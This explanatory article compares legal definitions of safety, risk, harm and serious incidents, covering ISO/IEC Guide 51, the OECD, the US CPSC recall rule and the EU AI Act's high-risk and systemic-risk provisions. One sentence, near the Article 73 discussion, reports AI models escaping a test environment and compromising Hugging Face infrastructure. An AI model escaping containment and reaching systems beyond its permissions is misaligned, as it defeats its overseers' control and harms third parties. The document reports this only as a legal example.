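# How Laws Define AI Safety, Risk and Harm, and What Each Definition Covers

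## What a legal definition of safety does

AI safety, in the loose sense, means protection from harm connected with artificial intelligence. The phrase appears in the names of laws, research institutes and international summits, but hardly any law defines it; South Korea's AI statute is a rare exception. Legislators usually define a narrower term, such as "serious incident" or "catastrophic risk", and attach duties to it. For example, *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act contains some seventy definitions, including "risk", "safety component", "serious incident" and "systemic risk", but none of "safety" or "AI safety". Older safety law has the same gap. The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which governs dangerous household goods, defines "risk of injury" but not "safety".

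The duties and penalties in a statute depend on how it defines terms such as safety, risk and harm. When an event falls within a definition, a particular company has to act, usually by reporting the event or reducing a risk, and an authority can punish the company if it doesn't. If the event falls outside the definition, the authority has nothing to enforce under that statute, however bad the event was, and the victim has to look to some other law. For example, if an AI system malfunctions and one hospital patient dies, that death is enough for a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act but not for a "catastrophic risk" in the US state bills on the most advanced models. Those bills require more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

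Incident reports are also useful beyond the case they describe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses, including preventing repeats, uncovering new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. If no definition covers an event, a company has no duty to report it, and the people who do this work may never hear of it.

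### Harm, hazard, risk, safety and security

Engineers settled on a vocabulary for safety long before the current AI laws, and legislators have borrowed from it. The main source is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

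A bottle of bleach under a kitchen sink is a hazard. A toddler alone in the kitchen is a hazardous situation, the toddler opening the bottle is the hazardous event, and the burned throat is the harm. A child-resistant cap doesn't remove the hazard, but it lowers the risk by making the harm less likely.

Under this scheme, safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a particular context, given its current values. A safe product therefore still has hazards. Because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

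The designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates the risk from each. The designer then reduces and reassesses each risk until it is tolerable. Changes to the design come first. Guards come second because they can fail, and instructions come last because people may not follow them.

Guide 51 leaves open how much risk is tolerable. It lists considerations such as cost, suitability for purpose and technical feasibility, and drafters have to revisit the answer as technology improves. This works for an engineering committee, which can debate a question for a year, but less well for a statute, because a company needs to know on a given day whether it has to report. Legislators therefore tend to replace "tolerable" with something firmer, such as a number of deaths, a list of forbidden uses, or at least an adjective like "serious"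 that courts can interpret.

The definition of safety in ISO/IEC Guide 51 has barely changed in forty years. The first edition, ISO/IEC (1990), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase from a 1986 vocabulary. In the 2014 edition, "acceptable" and "tolerable" are synonyms. ISO/IEC confirmed that edition in July 2025. A newer guide on humans and machines working together, IEC (2026), supplements Guide 51 without replacing it.

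The EU AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, but it leaves "harm" undefined. Guide 51 limits harm to damage to health, property or the environment, so a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity does no harm in that sense unless it damages their health. The EU's legislators evidently meant harm to include such cases, since the Act's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

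Safety and security overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. CSIS treats safety as managing the risks that stem from powerful models, and security as cyber and physical protection against malicious use. By those definitions, a model that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine is a safety problem, while the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) is a security problem. A model that helps someone plan a poisoning is arguably both. Chinese has one word for both ideas, and the British government has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

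According to the *safety* entry in Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, the meaning of "safety" can change when another word is added, gradually in "product safety" and completely in "functional safety". So readers can't work out what "AI safety" means in a law from the two words alone.

### Incidents and near misses

A risk is something that may happen; an incident has happened. For AI, the most widely useful definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote it for the organisation after a survey of more than 30 standards, frameworks and legal instruments. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or chain of events in which developing or using an AI system, or a fault in it, leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

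- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same list with a weaker link: the event "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms.

The four headings cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, hate speech and disinformation as breaches of fundamental rights, and a company's financial or reputational losses as harm to property. Training a model on proprietary data could be an incident before anyone uses the model. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm, and severity determines only an incident's grade. A serious AI incident requires a death, serious harm to health or comparable harm under another heading. An AI disaster disrupts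 a community or society to a degree that may exceed its capacity to cope.

In Guide 51, a "hazard" is a source of harm, such as bleach. For the OECD, it can also be an event that nearly caused harm, such as a toddler getting a hand on the bottle's cap. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, includes both "harms or near harms", according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Whether a law that requires companies to report "incidents" covers near misses therefore depends on how the law defines the word.

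The later paper by Perset and colleagues repeats the 2024 definitions of incident and hazard unchanged. It adds a reporting template with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. The criteria come partly from the OECD's portal on product recalls. Neither the definitions nor the template is binding, and Perset and Aranda left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

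### The six parts of a definition

The main things a developer of advanced models should do are the same in all nine sets of rules that CSIS compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The rules differ in which companies and models they cover, which risks count and how much harm is enough. These are all differences of definition, and comparing them requires breaking down every definition in the same way.

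Six parts of a legal definition of safety largely determine what it does, and they are easiest to see in a product recall rule that doesn't involve AI. Section 2064 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, in force since 1972 and amended several times, governs when companies must report a dangerous product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and when the CPSC can order a remedy.

| Part | Question | Answer in the US recall rule |
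|---|---|---|
| Interest protected | What is the law there to protect? | Life and health: death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness |
| Severity threshold | How much harm, or how grave a risk? | A "substantial" risk of injury to the public, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death; no figure |
| Causal link | How close must the connection to harm be? | A defect that "could create" the hazard; no injury need have happened |
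| Systems and companies covered | Which products, and whose? | Consumer products on the market; their manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| Exclusions | What falls outside, even if dangerous? | Motor vehicles, tobacco, pesticides, firearms, aircraft, many boats, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and food |
| Duty triggered | What must someone now do? | Inform the CPSC immediately; the CPSC may then order public notice, repair, replacement or refund |

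The threshold for reporting a problem to the authority is lower than the threshold for compelling a company to act. A company must report a defect that *could* create a substantial hazard. Before the CPSC can order a refund, it must determine, normally after offering a hearing, that the product does present one. A company must also report a product that breaks a binding safety rule, whether or not the breach endangers anybody. Whether a law covers an event therefore depends on which duty is at issue.

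The wording of the duty can matter as much as the threshold. According to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026), the CPSC reads "immediately" as within 24 hours, and a company that is unsure whether it has something to report normally gets no more than 10 business days to investigate. The company cannot wait to report until it has found the root cause. It is excused from reporting if it actually knows that the CPSC already has adequate information, but CPSC staff advise, "when in doubt, report."

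In June 2026 Daikin, a maker of air conditioners, agreed to pay an $8.5 million penalty for late reporting and to appoint a compliance monitor. Between 2017 and 2023 the company had received more than a dozen reports of fires involving one type of unit, and one report of a smoke inhalation injury. The CPSC alleged that by December 2019 Daikin had enough information to conclude that it should report, but did not do so immediately. The fires were relevant to the penalty as evidence of what Daikin knew. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, justified the settlement partly by Daikin's earlier reporting violations.

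The case fails if any part of the definition is not met. The same fault in a car heater would fall outside this Act, which excludes motor vehicle equipment, though other vehicle safety law may apply. A fault that could only scorch wallpaper, with no danger to people, would not create a "risk of injury".

Penalties can be larger than Daikin's. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) announced a settlement over late reporting of a fall hazard in treadmills. The penalty is just under the maximum for a related series of violations, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives as $17.15 million.

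### Statutes, regulations, standards and voluntary codes

Definitions of safety, risk and harm appear in four kinds of document, and the same words have different force in each.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, such as the Consumer Product Safety Act or the laws on advanced AI models in California and New York. A bill is a proposed law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, so its definitions bind nobody, although later bills resemble it in places. A statute may not require companies to comply until some time after it passes.

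In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers from a statute. In its regulation on the duty to report, as carried by the legal monitoring service Lexaris, the CPSC restates the statutory duty and reads it as calling for "a broad spectrum of safety related information". An agency can revise such a rule without a new vote in the legislature, as long as it stays within the statute. The word has a different meaning in EU law, where a "Regulation", such as the EU AI Act, is legislation that applies directly in every member state. For most purposes it is equivalent to a statute.

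Standards are technical documents that committees of experts write, and by default nobody has to follow them. Guide 51 is advice for the people who write them. But legislators can give a voluntary standard legal effect. Under the U.S. Code, a company must report a product that fails a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has formally relied. The CPSC can also make a rule that treats the presence or absence of a visible feature as a substantial hazard, if voluntary standards already cover the feature and have reduced injuries, and companies substantially comply with them. In the EU, European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

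A voluntary code is a set of commitments that companies choose to accept. Twenty AI companies signed the May 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which do not themselves give any regulator the power to fine a signatory that breaks them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is closer to law. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties apply to a company's models whether or not it signs, and following the code is a recognised way to show that it has met them. A definition in the code can therefore change what a company tests for and reports, even though the code creates no offence of its own.

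## The EU's product-safety definitions of risk and serious incident

The EU AI Act treats an AI system much as older EU laws treat a lift, a toy or a boiler. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, has to show that a high-risk system meets certain requirements before it goes on sale, and has to report serious incidents afterwards. The deployer, such as a hospital or employer that uses the system, has lighter duties. The Act's definitions determine which systems are high-risk and which incidents are serious. Some come almost unchanged from engineering, but others also cover discrimination and loss of privacy.

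### Risk

Article 3(2) uses Guide 51's "combination" of probability and severity but gives no method for combining them. Most people would multiply the two, but other methods fit the word equally well and give different answers.

Two imaginary heating controllers can have the same expected loss. Controller A ruins a €500 boiler in 20,000 homes every year, so its expected loss is 20,000 × €500, or €10 million a year. Controller B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of setting off a chain of gas explosions that does €10 billion of damage, but otherwise works perfectly. Its expected loss is 0.001 × €10 billion, which is also €10 million a year.

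| How to combine probability and severity | Score for A | Score for B | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| Raise the loss from each event to the power of 1.5, then multiply | About 224 million | 1 trillion | B, by a factor of about 4,500 |
| Ignore any event with less than a 1% chance per year, then multiply | 10 million | 0 | A |

Article 3(2) does not forbid any of these rules. The middle rule suits someone who thinks one disaster costing €10 billion is worse than 20 million separate losses of €500. A company applies something like the last rule when it dismisses a scenario as too remote to plan for.

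The choice matters because Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The maker of controller B could apply the last rule in good faith and conclude that it has nothing to reduce. A regulator might disagree, but couldn't use the definition to prove the maker wrong.

Technical standards could settle the question by prescribing a method, but they are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

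In the Act, the legislators settled most of what counts as high-risk in advance by listing products and uses, rather than by setting a threshold score under the risk formula. For products, the classification also depends on what counts as a safety component.

### Safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

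The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of how the safety-function and failure tests apply. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person steps into its cell has a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injury. A system that times the doors of a lift may exist only to move people faster, but it meets the failure test because a malfunction can injure someone. A program that recommends music in a connected toy meets neither test.

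The provider has a lot of control over the purpose test because it writes the instructions and advertising. It has less control over the failure test, where the evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can go wrong. Failure includes false alarms, missed detections, delays and gradual loss of accuracy. The draft guidelines count psychological trauma as endangerment if it significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary activities, but they exclude purely financial loss, damage to reputation and mere inconvenience.

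A failure also has to be more than a "theoretical possibility", but the guidelines give no figure for how likely it must be. The risk formula has the same problem. The maker of controller B could call a 1 in 1,000 chance theoretical, and the neighbours would probably disagree.

The Commission opened a consultation on these guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). About two months later the definition changed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It kept both tests and made four changes:

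- **Article 3(14)** now says when a component fulfils a safety function: its intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of certain functions, such as convenience, automation, quality control or better performance.
- **Article 6(1b)** overrides that exclusion if a system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
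- **Article 6(1c)** concerns products that need an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. Such an assessment no longer helps to make the AI in them high-risk.

Suppose an AI system adjusts combustion in a household gas boiler to save fuel. Because its purpose is efficiency, it has no safety function, and Article 6(1a) points towards not treating it as a safety component. But if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion and the system is a safety component.

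Suppose a different system learns when the family is at home and sets the heating schedule. If it fails, the house is cold or the bill is high. Article 6(1a) excludes this system, and Article 6(1b) doesn't reverse that exclusion.

The European Commission used this pair of examples in its draft guidelines and reached the same results under the old wording. The amendment therefore seems to have reclassified few products, but it put into binding law an interpretation that had previously appeared only in non-binding guidance. The guidelines also say that smart door locks, thermostats and child locks may be safety components, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them.

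The new text is less clear about property. For example, an AI system might save energy by adjusting the pressure in a tank at an unstaffed site. If it fails, the tank could burst and wreck the site without hurting anyone. Danger to property is enough under Article 3(14), but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". The provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the system and that nothing reverses the exclusion. A regulator could reply that a function capable of bursting a tank was never a "non-safety" function. The regulator's reading seems more natural, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

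### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Product-safety law has long expected manufacturers to plan for customers who don't follow the instructions. The AI Act's term for this kind of use is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

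Suppose a company sells software that calculates drug doses for adults. A tired nurse who enters a child's weight is misusing it in a foreseeable way. The same is perhaps true of a hospital that connects it to an AI agent that orders the drugs without checking the patient's age. It is harder to say whether the company should foresee a poisoner using the software to work out a fatal dose, because the definition has no test beyond the word "reasonably".

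Foreseeable misuse doesn't in itself make a system high-risk, because the classification depends on the intended purpose. A provider might therefore try to avoid the strict duties by writing "not for use in hiring" into its terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that exclusion doesn't count if the provider's examples or advertising promote the use anyway. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost everything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses too. On this reading, a chatbot advertised for any kind of office work could be a high-risk system, because office work includes sorting job applications.

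Customers can also change a system's status. If an employer gives a system that isn't high-risk a new, high-risk purpose, such as ranking job candidates, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

Once a system is high-risk, the provider has to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse, and harm from that misuse can be a serious incident.

### The two routes into the high-risk class

The product route in Article 6(1) applies to an AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or that is itself such a product. Annex I includes laws on lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before it goes on sale. A smart washing machine usually fails one or both of these conditions.

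Some laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission says in the draft guidelines that doing so doesn't change the classification. Otherwise a toymaker could take its product out of the high-risk class by choosing to assess it itself.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A program that screens job applications is therefore high-risk, even though it can't physically injure anyone. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile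 people.

The two routes overlap at critical infrastructure. Annex III covers AI systems that are safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Since Article 6(1a) applies to the whole Act, the 2026 exclusion also applies to these systems. A program that only improves the efficiency of a water company's billing is clearly excluded, but one that optimises pump speeds may be covered if a failure could contaminate the supply.

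The AI Act doesn't impose the same duties for every high-risk system. Annex I has two sections, and the Act's detailed requirements apply directly only to products in Section A. For products in Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, only a few articles apply, and any AI requirements must be set through the laws for those sectors. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The camera that protects workers from an industrial robot can therefore still be a high-risk AI system, but its provider won't have to report a serious incident under the AI Act if the camera fails and the robot crushes someone.

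### Serious incident

Article 3(49) deals with harm that has already happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- (a) someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption
- (c) someone breaches obligations in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
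- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm

Any one is enough, but a near miss doesn't count, however many people it could have killed.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers every AI system, but *Article 73* requires only providers of high-risk systems to report one. If conversations with a companion chatbot lead a user to suicide, the death may well fit the definition, but the provider must report it under Article 73 only if the chatbot is high-risk. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most advanced general-purpose models.

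#### Incidents and indirect causes

The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025). The Act doesn't define "incident" or "malfunction", but the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider stated. Misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour can qualify.

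This description of an incident works well for a broken sensor but less well for a system that does exactly what its designers planned. One of the draft's examples is a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If the designers included postcodes deliberately, nothing deviated from the plan. The Commission evidently wants to count such cases, but its description doesn't quite cover them.

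The draft uses a "but for" test for causation, under which an AI failure caused the harm if the harm wouldn't, or probably wouldn't, have occurred without it. The failure can cause harm indirectly, including through a human decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on that reading chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. In another, a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the people who are left.

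An incident counts only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or in a foreseeable misuse, and the draft excludes incidents due to users' wrong or unexpected use. These two rules could easily conflict. For example, if a doctor trusts a diagnostic program too much, the provider will blame user error, while the patient's lawyer will argue that the misuse was foreseeable.

#### Harm to health

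The European Commission took most of its list of serious health harms from guidance on medical devices, so the threshold is fairly low. The list includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, chronic disease, and any condition that puts a person in hospital or keeps them there longer. Serious psychological disease counts if it prevents significant life activities. A clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation can also count if the surgeons needed the extra time to prevent a worse injury.

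When an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, the error is probably a serious incident if the hospital keeps the patient in overnight, but probably not if the patient feels sick for an hour and goes home.

#### Disruption of critical infrastructure

A disruption must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident, and the second condition excludes many disruptions. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, engineers have to rebuild physical infrastructure, nobody can reconstruct lost patient records, or a power substation is beyond repair and will take years to replace.

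Suppose an AI system causes a two-day blackout in a large city and the operator then fully restores power. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it isn't a serious incident on this ground. If a patient on a home ventilator dies during the blackout, the death is a serious incident on health grounds.

#### Breaches of fundamental rights

The word "serious" appears in the other three limbs but not in limb (c). Read literally, limb (c) covers any breach of an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. The EU has many such obligations, including much of its equality and data protection law. A recruitment system that rejected a single applicant because of her sex would qualify, and one that kept her CV a week longer than allowed might also qualify.

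The European Commission interprets this part of the definition much more narrowly in its draft guidance, which says providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights. The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

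The Commission's main argument is that Article 73 concerns *serious* incidents, so every part of the definition must describe something serious. It also argues that if providers reported every small breach, the authorities would receive so many reports requiring no action that they might miss the important ones.

Opponents have a good reply based on the wording. When legislators use a word in three items of a list and leave it out of the remaining one, courts often assume the omission was deliberate. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which is otherwise very similar, requires a "serious" violation of rights. The AI Act also has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for certain breaches that affect people in several countries, so the legislators were able to require scale when they wanted to.

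It seems reasonable to read some degree of seriousness into "serious incident", but the large-scale requirement is harder to defend. A wrongful arrest after a false facial match can ruin a person's life, which is serious by any ordinary standard even if only one person is harmed. The draft's causation examples also fit awkwardly with the requirement. In one, a person is refused a loan because a system wrongly marked them as unreliable. The example shows an indirect cause, but a single refused loan would hardly be a breach "on a large scale".

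#### Harm to property and the environment

The draft guidance treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold produces odd results. Damage of €60 that makes a €1,000 bicycle unrideable passes the test, while damage of €2 million that stops a €50 million production line fails it, at 4% of the price. A regulator could still treat the damage to the production line as serious, because the draft also lists cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on effects.

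For environmental damage, the draft borrows from EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime. The main factors are the condition of the area before the damage, how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

#### Overlap with other reporting laws

Not all four limbs apply to every high-risk system. Many companies already have to report accidents under other EU laws, so Article 73 limits what they must report again. For AI systems in medical devices, it requires reports only under limb (c), the one on fundamental rights. The European Commission reads the Act the same way for many AI systems in finance. It also does so for the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, because two EU directives already require reports of major disruptions.

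As a result, an irreversible power failure caused by the AI that manages the grid would normally be reported to the authorities under infrastructure or cybersecurity law. Article 73 would apply if the same system systematically cut off poorer neighbourhoods first during a shortage. Limb (c) is therefore the only limb that applies in all these sectors, and its meaning is the most disputed.

### Whether the guidance is final and Article 73 applies

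The European Commission published the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November in an accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission still offered only the draft in its notice, and it doesn't appear to have published a final version by December. The draft is out of date in at least one respect, because it lists machinery among the products that fall under Article 73.

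Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change the date for Article 73, which is in a later chapter.

Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment postponed Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk. Article 6 will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027 and to products from August 2028. The most likely reading is that Article 73 is in force but binds nobody until Article 6 applies. A regulator could argue that a recruitment system already matches the description in Annex III and that its provider should report now, but that argument would rely on a classification that doesn't yet apply.

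In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable under its separate duty for general-purpose models, but that it may not require reporting of future ones.

### Are the definitions too vague, and do they suit rights?

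According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the AI Act leaves many of the terms in Article 3(49) undefined or vague, and industry has criticised the resulting confusion. Businesses have complained that they can't build a reporting procedure around such terms. A company has to decide within days whether a disruption is "irreversible" or a breach is big enough to report, and it risks a fine if it decides wrongly.

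The guidance clarifies the definitions fairly well for health, where it follows established practice for medical devices. It helps much less with fundamental rights, because it replaces an unclear phrase with "large scale" and gives no figure. Precise thresholds also have drawbacks. The American frontier laws use numbers such as 50 deaths, which are easy to apply but exclude an AI failure that kills 40 people. A vague word like "serious" at least lets a regulator respond to a harm that nobody predicted.

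The EU's product-safety definition of risk is hard to apply to rights. Product safety assumes that some failures are tolerable if they are rare or mild enough, but equality law mostly doesn't work that way. Suppose a recruitment system screens 100,000 applicants and rejects ten of them because of their ethnicity. An error rate of 0.01% would be excellent for most machines, but a discrimination lawyer would see ten people with a claim. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it gives no unit for measuring the severity of this harm, and it is unclear whether ten people are a "large scale".

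Discrimination is also harder to notice than an incident such as a boiler explosion. An applicant usually sees only a rejection email, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Under limb (c), the provider has to find that pattern and then conclude that its own system led to a breach of the law, which it has obvious reasons not to do.

The Act adds to equality and data protection law without replacing either, so the ten applicants can still bring claims under those laws. When a provider reports a breach of fundamental rights, the authority that receives the report must inform the public bodies that enforce those rights. The European Union strengthened the Act's protection of fundamental rights in 2026. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices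 products. A new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Article 4a is probably the best argument for applying product-safety methods to rights, because systematic testing can reveal discrimination that no individual applicant could prove. But on the Commission's narrow reading, a provider whose tests revealed the ten rejections might not have to report them, and the ten applicants might never learn that they had a claim.

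## The EU's definition of systemic risk from the most advanced models

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for. This works badly for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because the same model can draft a contract and debug a power station's software. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, and the strictest apply to models "with systemic risk".

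The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. One bank's failure is systemic if it can bring down other banks and cut off credit to people who never dealt with the first one. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) follows the idea from banking into climate policy and cybersecurity, where it usually concerns failures that spread between connected parts of a system. The AI Act's definition depends much more on how capable a single model is.

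### The wording of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which breaks down into four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market.
- That impact comes either from the models' reach or from harm to society as a whole, public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The harm can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable".
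- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

The word "specific" probably excludes more risks than any other part of the definition. It could mean that a risk exists only in the most capable models, or that it is much greater in them. Hacker and colleagues defend the second, looser meaning with the example of chemical weapons. An older model can also help someone make one, but a more capable model helps far more. If "specific" meant "exclusive", the definition might exclude even chemical weapons, which can't be what the legislators intended.

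The market condition is odd in a law that is partly about safety. The EU adopted the Act under its power to harmonise the single market, and Hacker and colleagues suspect that this is why the condition exists. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis and no such condition. A pandemic or a week without card payments would obviously affect the market. Disinformation that ruins one country's election would do so less clearly. It would probably have some effect on trade, but people object to it for other reasons.

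A popular but harmless model presumably doesn't qualify, because the word "risk" requires some possible harm. Under a literal reading, however, reach alone could count as the impact, so such a model might qualify. Theodoros Karathanasis, a researcher in Grenoble, also finds the wording ambiguous. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of his 2025 paper, "high-impact" and "significant impact" partly repeat each other. The terms allow two interpretations, which raise different problems about where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the market.

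The condition about propagation concerns how widely a model's flaws can spread. If a thousand companies build a flawed model into their products, all those products inherit the flaw, whereas a flaw in a model that one firm uses for its own paperwork mostly stays within that firm.

### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this definition recursive. The most advanced model always qualifies because it matches itself, even if it can't do much harm.

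A model can also stop qualifying without changing. Suppose a model has the top score on a virology test, 80, and two years later its rivals score 95. The old model no longer matches the most advanced models, even though it can still give the same help to someone planning an attack.

The Act also leaves unclear which models belong in the comparison. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. A laboratory's strongest unreleased model therefore arguably doesn't raise the threshold for other models.

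In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission rejects a fixed capability threshold and expects the threshold to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Hacker and colleagues think this "dynamic" interpretation creates the wrong incentives. Developers tend to move their safety staff to newer models, so their legal duties for an old model could end just as its security starts to decay. Hacker and colleagues prefer a "static" interpretation, in which the threshold stays roughly at the level of the best models in August 2024, when the Act entered into force. That would keep old models in the class, but it would also bring in more and more ordinary new models as they passed the 2024 level, and the rules would gradually stop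 singling out the most advanced models.

### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as amended to 27 July 2026) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

#### The compute threshold

Capabilities are difficult to measure, so Article 51 adds a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are calculations such as additions and multiplications. The provider can rebut this presumption by showing that the model lacks those capabilities.

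For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 5 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold, but could still produce a better model if the data were cleaner.

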